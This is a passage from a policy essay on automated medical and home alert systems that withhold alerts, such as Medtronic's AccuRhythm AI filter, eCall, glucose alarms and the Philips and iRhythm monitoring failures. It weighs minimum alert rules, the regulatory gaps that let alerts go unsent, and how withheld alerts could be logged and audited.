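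The 1.8% figure refers to alerts, not patients. If the filter hides one alert from someone who has atrial fibrillation every week, the next can still lead to a diagnosis. Abbott's system, including its filter, identified every patient with atrial fibrillation in a study with 135 analysable patients, but these patients had symptoms that drugs had failed to control, so they probably had many episodes. A patient who has had an unexplained stroke might have a single 20-minute episode in a year, and if the filter hides it, doctors may not prescribe the drug that could prevent a second stroke. Medtronic's software lets infrequent pauses through, and a similar exception for a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation seems sensible.

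### What the clinic can see

Clinicians don't normally see the episodes that AccuRhythm AI classes as false, but the system does keep some record of them. In *Continuous Monitoring with Implantable Loop Recorders After Cryoballoon Ablation* (Foti, Di Silvestro and colleagues, 2025), doctors at four Italian centres received reports from the software on likely false alarms. The researchers classified the 102 episodes that it removed. Only 11 were electrical noise, and the other 91 were fast atrial rhythms, chaotic rhythms or repeated extra beats. If the researchers were right, none of the 102 was atrial fibrillation, but most were real irregularities that some cardiologists might have wanted to know about.

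In its public descriptions of the filter, Medtronic doesn't mention a way for a clinic to switch it off for one patient or for all. It refers doctors to the device manual for details.

Not every manufacturer chooses to hide episodes. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues explain in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025) that Biotronik's software labels episodes as probably false but leaves them in the clinician's view. This saves less time than hiding them, because somebody may still read them, but a clinician who doubts a label can check it against the recording. A company could also hide the episodes by default and let the clinic open them with one click, which would keep most of the time savings.

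### Results from clinics

Some clinics have had smaller gains than the company's figures suggest. In a study of 800 patients, AccuRhythm AI cut false atrial fibrillation alerts by 33% and false pause alerts by 62% (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025, *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*). Still, among 465 patients with a Reveal LINQ, the share with at least one false alarm fell from 55.5% to 15.1%. All the remaining false alarms came from patients whose implants picked up a weak signal from each heartbeat, so careful placement of the implant may matter as much as better software.

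Alexander and colleagues studied 445 patients in the Scottish health service, nearly all of whom had a recorder because of fainting. The number of alerts that staff had to read fell 41%, from 4,261 before the filter started to 2,509 afterwards. In the later period the filter hid 1,007 alerts, or 29% of those that staff would otherwise have seen, and the rest of the drop came from implants sending fewer alerts. The study describes 12 months of follow-up from 25 May 2025 but appeared on 22 April 2026, so the later period must have been shorter than the earlier one, which alone would reduce the number of alerts.

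The researchers estimated that the filter saved 185 to 218 hours of staff time a year. That is 83 to 98 hours for every 200 patients, less than half the 205 hours Medtronic projects for the Reveal LINQ. They did not assess patient outcomes. Of the hidden alerts, 887 were for atrial fibrillation, and if one in 150 was real, as in the calculation above, the filter hid about six real alerts. The true number may well be lower, because atrial fibrillation is probably less common in people who faint than in people who have had a stroke.

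In the same study, 7% of patients, about 31 people, produced more than 90% of the alerts. Adjusting those patients' implants might remove much of the burden without hiding anything about the other 414.

In the largest study of the filter, which compared devices across 140 American clinics, Katapadi and colleagues found that the LINQ II produced 58.5% fewer alerts needing no action than other recorders did. Medtronic paid the publication fee and employed two of the authors. More importantly, the researchers counted only alerts that technicians had dismissed, so the study can't show how many real alerts the filter hid.

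### Why false alarms persist

Filters have not solved the problem of false alarms. Implicity, a French company that sells software for monitoring heart implants, asked independent experts to judge 2,659 episodes from 1,710 patients with implants from four manufacturers. DAIC's *New Study Uncovers Why False Positives Persist in AI-Equipped Implantable Cardiac Monitors* (2026) reports that in devices with the manufacturer's own AI, 32.9% of episodes needed no action and the experts could not classify another 30.6%. In devices without it, the figures were 45.4% and 20.1%. The remaining episodes, which presumably deserved attention, made up almost the same share of both groups, at 36.5% and 34.5%. The researchers picked at least one episode of every type from each device, so these proportions don't reflect what a clinic normally sees.

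The study identified two main causes of false alarms. Manufacturers' software doesn't always define an abnormal rhythm the way clinical guidelines do, so it may flag harmless extra beats as serious. Implants also fail to sense some heartbeats, and 46.8% of the episodes they labelled as pauses were false alarms of this kind. A filter in the cloud can catch some of these errors, but it has only the recording the implant sends. *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (2026) also found many false alarms from all the manufacturers it compared, despite their use of AI.

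Implicity adds a second filter on top of the manufacturer's. In *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts* (2026), Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues report that it kept 98.3% of real episodes from devices that already had AI and rejected 61.6% of the false ones. HCPLive's *FDA-Cleared, AI-Assisted ECG Analyzer Algorithm Reduces False Positives in ICMs* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared Implicity's newest version in July.

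Two good filters in a row can lose more real alerts than either company reports for its own filter. If the Reveal LINQ's filter keeps 98.2% of real alerts and a second one keeps 98.3% of what remains, the clinic receives about 96.5%, and the loss nearly doubles from 1.8% to 3.5%. This estimate is rough because the two companies tested different episodes. Katapadi and colleagues similarly warn that too many layers may make a system less sensitive.

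### Decisions made through product design

A company can withhold alerts without any AI by choosing what its product does. Apple, for example, turns on fall detection automatically only for wearers aged 55 and over, while crash detection on its newer watches is on for everyone. A 40-year-old with epilepsy who never opens the settings may therefore have a watch that calls for help after a car crash but not after a fall in her kitchen. Apple has a plausible reason, since younger people fall less often and probably jump about more, but it chose the cut-off, and most wearers will never think about it.

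Amazon made a similar choice when it left 911 calls out of Alexa's default features and offered access to agents by paid subscription instead. Because the speaker can order groceries, a customer without the subscription might reasonably expect it to be able to call an ambulance too.

OpenAI divided the decision differently in a ChatGPT feature announced in May. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can name one other adult whom the company may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept the role, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. If software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send a notice, which gives the general reason for concern but no transcript.

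Users decide whether to turn on ChatGPT's alert feature and whom it involves, but OpenAI sets the threshold and makes the final decision to send an alert. Alerts go to a friend or relative rather than to a clinician or emergency service, although ChatGPT may separately encourage the user to contact one. Human review should spare people some embarrassing false alarms. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, which may be acceptable for some conversations about despair but would be far too slow for a cardiac arrest. To use this arrangement for urgent events, a home system would need staff ready at all hours, as a monitoring service has.

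### Fixed filters and general AI agents

Between updates, the AccuRhythm AI filter applies the same learned rule to the same kind of recording, so its error rate in one large test is a fair guide to its later decisions on similar patients. A general AI agent is software that can take in speech, images and medical notes, reason about them, and use tools such as a phone. It would instead decide case by case whether to call someone.

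An agent might do much better than a fixed filter in unusual cases, because a fixed filter can't use information that its designers didn't anticipate. If an agent had read Mr YZ's medical notes, it could have worked out that Huntington's disease might be hiding an injury, and asked him to look at his ankle. It might also recognise that the shape on the sofa was a dog.

It is hard to know how often such an agent would be wrong. Its decision may depend on the notes it has read, the wording of its instructions and the way the occupant speaks, and a test of one combination is weak evidence about others. In the bedroom test by Junca and Junca, a single sentence in the instructions changed how many falls a general model caught. That model only had to judge whether someone had fallen, while an agent that decides whether to call must also judge how badly the person is hurt and what she would want.

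To be 95% confident that its agent misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a company would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. Simulated emergencies make this affordable, but experience with fall detectors has shown that staged events can be poor predictors of performance in real homes.

Published research offers little experience of agents acting alone. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 AI systems for care outside hospital. In 67 of them, the software analysed data, raised alerts or made recommendations, and people decided what to do. In 22, the software also prepared or carried out an action, and seven of these systems had reached trials with real users. Only four of the 93 were in sustained routine use, and all four left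 the action to people.

The review covers research papers, so it leaves out many commercial products. An Apple Watch calls the emergency services without a person's approval, but it follows a fixed rule about movement and time. Ragusa and colleagues did not assess clinical effectiveness, so their figures show how far developers have taken these systems, not how reliably an agent would call for help. Until someone measures that reliability in real homes, it seems reasonable to let an agent send alerts that a fixed rule would miss, but not cancel alerts that the rule would send. Occupants would have to accept some extra false alarms.

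### The company's interests

Medtronic sells its implants to clinics and hospitals, whose staff deal with the false alarms, while patients suffer most from a missed diagnosis. The company advertises that its filter saves staff 401 hours a year for every 200 LINQ II patients. Alexander and colleagues advise health services to count such savings when they choose which recorder to buy. That advice is sensible, but it also rewards manufacturers for withholding more alerts.

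A defender can reply that a company would lose doctors' trust and might face lawsuits if it withheld too many real alerts. Fear of blame could even make it send too many alerts. But this pressure works only if somebody discovers the missing alerts. The Reveal LINQ figures in Medtronic (2024) are hard for outsiders to check because they come from a white paper that the company describes as "data on file".

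Independent tests with published results would help more than trust in the company's motives. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* reports that filters from several manufacturers keep between 95.6% and 99.4% of real episodes of atrial fibrillation and similar fast rhythms. The worst result implies about seven times as many lost alerts as the best. A clinic can't tell whether the difference comes from the filters or the tests unless someone runs all the filters on the same recordings.

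### Patients and homes outside the tests

A filter's error rate may not hold for people unlike those it was tested on. Doctors were monitoring about 65% of the LINQ II patients in Medtronic's 2023 analysis for known or suspected atrial fibrillation, including after unexplained strokes, and 23% for fainting. In the Scottish study, 99% of patients had fainted. The same filter ran for both groups, although the international guidance for heart clinics recommends different settings for them.

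The filter's exceptions partly address this objection. Patients who faint can mark the episode, and the software lets marked episodes through. Patients who have had a stroke are less well protected, because they may feel nothing during a short episode of atrial fibrillation. To stay within tested limits, a manufacturer could switch the filter off by default for these patients or publish separate error rates for them.

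Makers of fall detectors generally have a weaker claim to set defaults because so many of their tests involve healthy volunteers falling onto mats. A company that has tested its software only this way has little basis for withholding an alert when an 84-year-old woman slides slowly off her bed.

Central control can also spread a mistake to thousands of people at once, as when a fault at Philips kept some heart-monitor events from the technicians who should have reviewed them. Once the company knows about a mistake, though, central control lets it correct the mistake everywhere.

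### Updates that nobody at home agreed to

Medtronic applied a new release of the filter to all LINQ II implants in July 2023. By May 2024, it had also added the filter through the cloud to every Reveal LINQ in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, with no action required of patients. For Americans with a Reveal LINQ, the company could then hide some alerts that would previously have reached their clinics, without changing the implant itself or needing their agreement.

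Asking every patient would have a drawback too, because people who didn't reply would keep the older software. The 2023 release seems to have been an improvement. Medtronic (2021) reported that the original filter removed 74.1% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and kept 99.3% of real ones, and the company reported 88.2% and 99% for the new release. But when Junca and Junca tested a general AI model, each newer version caught fewer laboratory falls, and a family would have had no way to tell whether an update was better or worse.

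Before an update, a company could run the new version silently alongside the old one on the same events, then publish how many real alerts each would have hidden. Clinics could have the right to delay an update that hides more. Most homes have nobody to assess these figures, so the safer default for a fall detector would be to keep the old threshold until the occupant, or whoever may decide for her, accepts a change that would withhold more alerts.

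## The case for minimum rules that no one in the home can switch off

A manufacturer may choose an unsafe default, an occupant may not know what she has agreed to, a son may lengthen the delay before an alert so that he can sleep, and a clinic may be closed. Supporters of minimum rules conclude that, for a few very dangerous events, the law or a technical standard should require an alert that no user, family member or company may switch off.

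The case for such a rule is strongest when an occupant doesn't answer. If a system detects a probable fall or a loss of pulse, asks the occupant if she is all right and gets no reply for a minute, the rule would require it to alert someone able to come. An emergency is more likely when she doesn't answer, and missing it would be worse, since a person who can't answer probably can't phone anyone either. Both factors favour an alert under the threshold formula. A rule covering every fall would be much harder to defend, because most people who can answer can also say what help they want.

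The rule would also cover people who never chose the settings, such as a visiting brother who collapses in front of a wall-mounted radar sensor. It could stop an abusive relative from being the only person who learns of an injury.

### Alarm standards for medical devices

IEC 60601-1-8, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main international standard on medical device alarms. It covers medical electrical equipment, such as ventilators and patient monitors. In this standard, an alarm is usually a sound or light that prompts an operator to act, whereas a home alert often has to reach somebody miles away.

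Under the standard, only the manufacturer should be able to store the factory default alarm settings, and only the "responsible organisation", typically a hospital, should be able to store its own defaults. Operators can save personal settings but not overwrite either set of defaults. *Subclause 6.7*, in an annotated copy of the standard, explains why. On some older equipment, operators had changed the defaults, sometimes by accident, and colleagues then relied on alarm settings that were no longer there. Passwords didn't always prevent this, because some manufacturers had printed them in service manuals that staff could read.

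The standard doesn't support an alarm that nobody can silence. *Subclause 6.8.1* requires every alarm system to have at least one way to stop its signals, since constant noise makes people worse at their work and can hide a new alarm. *Subclause 6.8.3* lets a manufacturer offer a way to switch off every alarm indefinitely, but only after weighing the risk of constant alarms against the risk of none. The equipment must then give periodic reminders that the alarms are off, and only the responsible organisation may decide whether the function is available.

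This arrangement resembles the alarm policies of accredited American hospitals, but it may achieve little in a private house. Under the parent standard, IEC 60601-1, the patient, the operator and the responsible organisation can be the same person at home. The occupant, or in practice whichever relative set up the device, could then change a setting reserved for the organisation.

A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-11, covers home equipment. It applies whether a lay person or a professional operates the device (BSI, *IEC 60601-1-11:2015+A1*, 2015). The contents list in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2015) shows only two additional alarm requirements, for generating alarm signals and for their volume.

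Neither standard requires anyone to build an alarm. BSI's *IEC 60601-1-8* states that the alarm standard doesn't specify which equipment needs an alarm system or what should trigger it. Johner Institute's *IEC 60601-1-8*, a guide from a German consultancy, adds that the standard sets no specific requirements for accuracy. A fall detector could therefore have perfect alarm sounds and still miss half of all falls.

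Committees that write standards for particular devices can go further. IEC guidance gives them model wording for capping how long a user may pause an alarm, with a critical care ventilator as an example, and for restricting how far anyone can move an alarm limit. A standard for home fall detectors could use both, for example by limiting pauses to two minutes and stopping an app from raising the alert threshold beyond a tested value. These would be minimum rules, although manufacturers would need a legal or commercial reason to follow them.

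### Where American oversight begins

In the United States, the FDA oversees medical devices, but many consumer products that measure the body fall outside its rules. Under *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk products for fitness, sleep and similar purposes are medical devices or, if they are, whether they meet the requirements for such devices. The guidance is not binding, and the agency notes that inclusion under it doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

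Alerts can take a product outside this policy. A wearable may report pulse or blood pressure for wellness purposes if the manufacturer has validated the values. It stops being a wellness product if it measures them for medical monitoring or alerting, or if its alarms recommend a specific clinical action. The maker may still include a notice that seeing a professional could help, as long as the notice doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or form part of continuing alerts to manage a condition.

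These limits are sensible if the main worry is untested gadgets frightening healthy people, but they also give manufacturers a reason to leave alerts out. A company whose watch records a dangerously slow pulse and shows it on a graph may avoid FDA review, and the policy doesn't require it to add an alert. A competitor whose watch warns the wearer to get urgent treatment probably can't avoid review.

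The guidance doesn't mention fall detection. A fall is not a disease, and a manufacturer can describe its detector as a safety or communication product, so how the guidance applies may depend on the manufacturer's claims. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the regulation of wearables with sensors and some AI applications as unclear, a problem the new guidance only partly addresses.

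FDA review doesn't guarantee that an alert will go out. The agency cleared Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, whose purpose is to withhold alerts from clinics.

### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to a minimum rule. It requires devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters to have appropriate alarm systems that alert the user to situations that could lead to death or a severe deterioration in health. But the user may be the patient, who can't respond if she is unconscious, and the requirement doesn't include calling an ambulance.

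The regulation covers products that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease or an injury, and it excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. A radar sold to "give families peace of mind" therefore has a fair chance of falling outside the regulation, even if it is identical to one sold for patients recovering from a stroke.

The EU's AI Act instead lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. One entry covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or to serve as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". At first sight, this seems to include a home device that decides whether someone needs an ambulance.

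The entry probably doesn't cover most home devices. A radar that classifies a movement as a fall is assessing sensor data, not a call from a person. If it then decides not to ring 112, the European emergency number, it hasn't dispatched an ambulance or prioritised one call over another. Software at a monitoring service is more likely to be covered, because a pendant call comes from a person and the software may decide how urgent it is.

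The wording on triage is the most open to argument. A robot that asks a woman on the floor where it hurts, and then decides whether she needs an ambulance, is doing much the same job as a triage nurse, while a simple fall detector is not. Oddly, a company could then take on more legal duties by giving its system better questions to ask.

An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. This route would cover many AI heart monitors, but not a radar that its maker sells as a household gadget.

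The high-risk duties haven't started. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The duties cover areas such as risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A company could meet all of them with a system that never calls an ambulance, so long as it had properly assessed and disclosed that design.

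A consumer device sold without medical claims, such as a wall radar or companion robot, may therefore fall outside the alarm standards, the FDA's device rules, the European device regulation and the AI Act's high-risk list. Other product safety laws still apply to it, but they don't specify whom it must alert. A standard for homes might fill part of the gap. iTeh's *Alarm Systems* (2025) describes a European draft on hazard warnings in residential buildings, which includes reliable connections to smart-home and assisted-living systems. That might help with failures like Mr Cauthery's, whose smoke alarm wasn't connected to his telecare system.

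### Cars that call for help

The closest precedent for a minimum rule is in cars. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) requires manufacturers to permanently install a system called eCall in new types of passenger cars and light vans. If sensors detect a severe accident, the car automatically calls 112, sends its location and opens a voice line to an operator. Occupants can also make the call by pressing a button.

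An owner may prefer a private service, such as one run by the carmaker, but the public 112 system must take over if that service fails. The owner can also return to the public system at any time. The European Union wanted the public service to be "always automatically available", whatever the owner bought. The car must also warn its occupants if a critical failure would prevent a call. The home equivalent would be a detector that could send alerts to a private monitoring service but would switch to a public one if the subscription lapsed or nobody answered.

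The regulation gives the owner no explicit right to disable the automatic call, but there may be a way to do it. A forum post, *Is it possible to disable the eCall surveillance system*, quotes the European operating standard for eCall, EN 16072:2015, as allowing maintenance staff to disable automatic calls permanently at the owner's request. The post is weak evidence, and the standard may not determine what an approved car allows. The quotation is at least plausible, because the regulation lists that standard among those on which the technical requirements must be based, where applicable.

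If the quotation is accurate, eCall uses a compromise that would suit homes fairly well. A driver, a passenger or a controlling partner with the phone app can't switch off the call on a whim. An owner with a settled objection can still have it disabled, but must ask a third party to do it.

The rule came with strict privacy limits, which probably made it easier to accept. The system must not track the car constantly and can keep only its last three locations. Manufacturers must prevent it from exchanging personal data with private services. A home radar monitors people in their bedrooms, so a compulsory alert would need limits at least as strict.

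However, the comparison with car crashes is flawed because a fall at home is harder to recognise than a severe crash, which leaves clear physical evidence such as a triggered airbag. A fall also mostly endangers the person who fell, while a crash happens on a public road where other people may be hurt.

### A glucose alarm with a fixed limit

Some people with diabetes wear a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every few minutes. Very low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, and it can impair judgement before the wearer notices anything wrong. Dexcom's G6 and G7 monitors have an "Urgent Low" alarm at 55 milligrams per decilitre. The wearer can adjust most of the other alerts but cannot change this alarm's level or turn it off.

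This design addresses the objection that fixed alarms take control from someone who knows her own body. A person may manage her diabetes very well and still be unable to judge an episode of severe low blood sugar while she is having it. Much the same is true of a woman with a head injury who tells a robot dog that she is okay.

The alarm is a weaker precedent for calling an ambulance. It wakes the wearer, and perhaps a relative who follows her readings, so a false alarm interrupts their sleep for a few minutes. It is also triggered by a measurement with a widely accepted danger level, and there is no such measurement for falls. A wearer who is tired of the alarm can still take off the sensor.

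### What false calls cost the emergency services

Emergency calls from cars are a precedent for such rules, but they also show the risk of false alarms. *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), by the European Emergency Number Association, reports that emergency centres in 15 countries received 356,746 eCalls in 2024, of which only 53,682 (15%) were for real emergencies. The share varied widely between countries. All 18 eCalls in Malta were real, while 98.3% of Portugal's 15,626 were not. These totals include calls that people made with the button, so they don't give the error rate of the crash sensors.

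There were about 5.6 false calls for each real one. By the threshold formula, the system is worthwhile on average if missing a real emergency is more than about six times as bad as handling a false call, which seems easy to satisfy. But this assumes that nobody else would have reported the real emergencies. On a busy road somebody usually would, so eCall probably does most of its good on empty roads. By the same reasoning, a rule for automatic calls from homes would favour people who live alone over couples.

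False calls also change how operators behave. EENA reports that emergency centres have had to set up procedures and resources for filtering eCalls. It objects to sending help only to verified accidents, because eCall is most valuable when the people in the car can't speak. A minimum rule for homes could fail in the same way if silent calls from fall detectors were nearly always false, because operators would learn to treat silence as a sign of a false alarm.

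Homes could easily produce more false calls than cars do. At the rate Google found in its study of its pulse feature, about 6.6 million watches would make as many unintended calls a year as there were false eCalls in those 15 countries.

A rule that applied only when the occupant stayed silent would send far fewer false alerts. If people at home cancelled false alarms as reliably as the smartwatch study estimated for the daytime, the 1,000 homes in the invented example would have one unanswered false alarm about every six days under the loose threshold, or 160 a day across a million homes. The real number would surely be higher, since people sleep, take off their hearing aids and leave the room. A monitoring service could still handle these alarms before anyone called an ambulance.

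In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars calls to 911 with an artificial or prerecorded voice except for emergency purposes. Some cities and counties also forbid alarm systems from dialling 911 with a recorded message. A minimum rule that made every detector call 911 directly could therefore conflict with local law and annoy emergency staff. Sending alerts to a staffed centre first would avoid most of these problems.

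### Standards for not calling

The alarm industry has a standard for deciding when to involve the police. The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety* describes five levels for intrusion alarms. Monitoring centres assign each alarm a level after trying to confirm it and combining what they learn with existing data.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No call for service |
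| 1 | Call, with little or no additional information |
| 2 | Call, with a person confirmed or highly probable but intent unknown |
| 3 | Call, with a confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | Call, with a confirmed threat to life |

Level 0 shows that a public safety standard can openly permit a withheld alert. Level 1 is just as important, because under it a lack of information doesn't by itself justify withholding an alert. According to The Monitoring Association's *TMA Standards*, the standard covers "unauthorized human activity", so it doesn't apply to falls. A medical version could reserve level 0 for cases where someone had confirmed that no help was needed, and treat an unanswered check as at least level 1. Mr YZ's call would still have been a difficult case, because he did answer.

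Emergency services also screen calls themselves. In New Orleans, an AI tool has handled some duplicate reports of car crashes since 2023. In the summer of 2026, news outlets claimed that AI was replacing the city's 911 operators. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) and TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) corrected this claim.

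According to the agency's own account, OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the tool takes a call only if responders already know about a crash, every operator is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of the crash. It asks whether the call is about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the tool tells them they may hang up unless they were involved or have more information. The agency keeps a log and a recording of every call.

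The tool exists because duplicate calls can delay help for other callers. A co-founder of Carbyne, which built it, told Government Technology that a caller with a heart attack would go to the back of a "blind" queue behind people reporting the same wreck. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that the tool handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single accident, which frees about an hour a day for each dispatcher. An agency spokesman said an audit during the trial found every call "processed properly", but the agency did not define the phrase. Two Tulane University professors pointed out that no city or national policy specifically governs such uses of AI, and that the system doesn't explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI.

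The most useful idea for homes is the condition that responders already know about the crash. The tool only has to judge whether a call is about that same crash, not whether the crash is serious. A home system could similarly withhold an unanswered alert only when a person able to respond has already acknowledged the event. An unread text to a sleeping daughter wouldn't count as acknowledgment.

### Overruling the occupant

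One objection to a minimum rule is that it is paternalistic, since a competent adult has the right to refuse an ambulance. Supporters can reply that the rule mostly restrains the relatives and companies who choose the settings. It also doesn't force treatment on anyone, because an occupant can still send the crew away.

The police shooting of Kenneth Chamberlain shows why that last reply is too simple. Someone who fears the police, or who can't pay for an ambulance, has a serious reason not to want a compulsory call. A rule could partly meet this objection by requiring an alert to someone able to help, such as a nurse or a neighbour with a key, and letting the occupant choose that person. If that person doesn't acknowledge the alert within a few minutes, it would go to an emergency service.

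Some people would still refuse an alert, such as a woman with a do-not-resuscitate order who doesn't want her watch to call for help when her pulse stops. A rule without exceptions would override her choice to guard against other people's carelessness. A better rule would let her opt out after talking with someone outside the household, who would check that she understood the choice and was making it freely. Nobody in the home could then switch the alert off alone, and a tired or abusive relative couldn't do it for her.

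### Devices that people unplug

People may stop using a system they can't control. An occupant can unplug a wall radar, just as the woman with the bed sensor tore out its cable. That would also stop the alerts that the system's owner had been happy to receive.

Suppose 5 in 100 occupants would switch off emergency alerts if the app let them. If a minimum rule led more than 5 in 100 to unplug the device, fewer homes would have emergency alerts than without it. That margin is small, so a rule that caused frequent unwanted visits could easily do more harm than good. A rule that applied only to unanswered checks would be more likely to help, because most people would rarely notice it.

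People can see that a device has been unplugged, but a family may rely on a radar on the wall for years after somebody has turned off its alerts in a hidden setting. The hospital alarm standard addresses this problem with reminders, and eCall does so with a failure warning. A home rule could require something similar, so that an occupant or visitor could see at once that a system would not call for help.

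### Rules that fall behind the technology

Laws take a long time to write and longer to change. The idea for eCall came from a German youth science competition in 2001, but the requirement applied to new types of car only from 31 March 2018, and manufacturers could keep selling older models without it. The systems rely on 2G and 3G phone networks, which several countries are now shutting down, so millions of cars may lose the ability to call for help. EENA describes no clear solution, though the European Commission has suggested upgrading older cars, possibly with add-on devices.

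Regulating the result instead of the equipment is part of the answer. A rule for home systems might require them to reach a person within three minutes of an unanswered check, and let the company choose between radar, cameras and a robot. But regulators would still need a way to test compliance. The eCall regulation accepts only systems that a laboratory can test, which requires detailed technical standards. For new cars, EU law has replaced those standards with ones for 4G and 5G networks, which apply to new vehicle types from January 2026 and to all new vehicles from January 2027.

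A detailed rule can also lock in a poor detector. If the law had fixed an alert threshold for the fall sensors of 2015, companies might have had to keep sending alerts that a better model could identify as false. A minimum rule should therefore specify as little as possible about how a system detects a fall, and focus on what happens when the occupant doesn't answer the system's question.

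## Whether anyone can check the alerts that were never sent

A rule about unanswered checks protects people only if somebody finds out when a system breaks it. People notice a false alarm at once because it wakes the daughter or brings a crew to the door, but when a system wrongly withholds an alert, it looks as if nothing happened. If the woman on the floor eventually gets up by herself, or dies and her doctor blames her heart, perhaps nobody will ever connect what happened with the system.

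People who adjust a system therefore see mostly false alarms. Each one gives a son a reason to lengthen the delay and a company a reason to make its filter stricter. Missed emergencies are reasons to do the opposite, but they rarely lead to complaints. Alert thresholds could rise for years without anybody deciding that they should.

Errors can stay hidden for a long time, even in a service with trained staff and a regulator. Yet the arguments for trusting companies, clinicians or occupants mostly assume that errors will come to light, so somebody can correct them.

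### Two years of missing heart alerts

Philips runs a service in the United States for people who wear a heart sensor at home. The sensor sends recordings of the heart's electrical activity to software called the Monitoring Service Application. Technicians review the events the software passes to them and notify the clinician who ordered the monitoring if an event is serious enough.

According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the software failed to route some events properly from July 2022 to July 2024, so no technician reviewed them. Some of these events met the criteria for notifying the clinician, including atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be fatal) and heart block, in which electrical signals have trouble reaching the heart's lower chambers.

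The immediate reason, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), was that a step called Secondary Analysis was off. The agency lists the cause as "use error", while Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue". Neither explains who turned the step off or why. The fault was in software that the company ran for patients, although "use error" might suggest that they had mishandled their sensors. The FDA can revise its finding until it closes the recall.

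The same record lists a quantity of about 130,000, 41,282 customers, and a single copy of the software in use. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* describes the 130,000 as sensor patches, but the record doesn't specify the unit or show how many patients lost an alert. The single copy matters more because one wrong setting could affect every customer at once.

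The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)*, a guide to its database of incident reports, the agency warns that a report is not itself evidence that a device caused the harm. Some of the 111 people might have been harmed anyway. But the true number could be higher, because most doctors had no reason to suspect that anything was missing until the company wrote to them.

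### Who could have noticed, and who told the patients

Patients could not easily notice the missing alerts. Many of these rhythms cause no symptoms, and a person wearing a monitor naturally assumes that no alert means her heart is fine. Doctors got reports with events missing, which looked just like reports on healthier hearts. The technicians saw only what the software sent them. Hospital staff treating a collapse might have wondered why the monitor had found nothing, but each would have seen only a case or two.

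Only Philips had counts of both the events that came in and the events that reached a technician. Comparing the two daily would probably have exposed the fault quickly, unless the missing events were too small a share of the total to stand out. Philips says it found the problem itself, from what it calls post-market surveillance signals, but the fault lasted two years, and the company sent its letters on 18 December 2024, about five months after the faulty period ended.

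The letters went to clinics, and Philips said it would not contact patients directly. The FDA notice makes health care providers responsible for informing them. Each practice had to log on to a website, read the letter, look through its list of patients and tell Philips whether to reprocess the recordings of all, some or none of them. Newly found events would appear in a revised report on the site, and even urgent ones would not come through the usual channels.

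Doctors can explain whether an old episode still matters, which is a reasonable argument for leaving this to them. But a patient whose doctor had retired, or had ticked "none", might never learn that her monitor had missed something.

### A patch that stopped sending

Another home heart monitor withheld alerts because of a limit in its design. The Zio AT, a patch made by iRhythm, sends events through a small wireless unit. The FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) describes a cap of 100 patient-triggered events and 500 device-detected events. Once the patch reached the cap, it stopped sending. The instructions for doctors and patients didn't include the cap, although a small, unexplained alert appeared on the doctor's report when a patch was near it.

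FDA inspectors (2022) found 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that, because of the cap, doctors had not heard about while the patient was wearing the patch. In one fatal case, a doctor had asked for immediate notice of dangerous rhythms but received it eight days after the patient died. According to the patient manual, the patch and wireless unit "do not flash or make noise" when working normally, so a patch that had stopped sending looked the same as one with nothing to send.

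The inspectors also found heart data that iRhythm had held back because a patient's registration was incomplete, sometimes while it waited for billing or insurance details. The company told the FDA that the cap was a design limitation and not a fault. The agency replied that it was a fault because patches were reaching the cap more often than the design intended.

These errors were probably discovered partly because the patch also keeps a full recording, which iRhythm analyses after the patient stops wearing it. A doctor could then compare the final report with the notices that had arrived. Most fall detectors have no second recording for comparison unless somebody chooses to keep one.

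### Keeping a log, and reading it

A log of withheld alerts would make some of this checking possible at home. For each event, it would need to record the time, some of the sensor evidence, the estimated probability of an emergency, the threshold and software version in use, and the reason for withholding the alert. It should also identify who chose the relevant setting, so that a family can tell a company default from a change made by a son.

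Even a complete log omits events that the sensor never registered, such as a slow slide off the bed that the radar classified as ordinary movement. The recorded reason can also be wrong. The monitoring service had logged Mr YZ's call as accidental, and someone skimming a page of accidental calls would have overlooked it.

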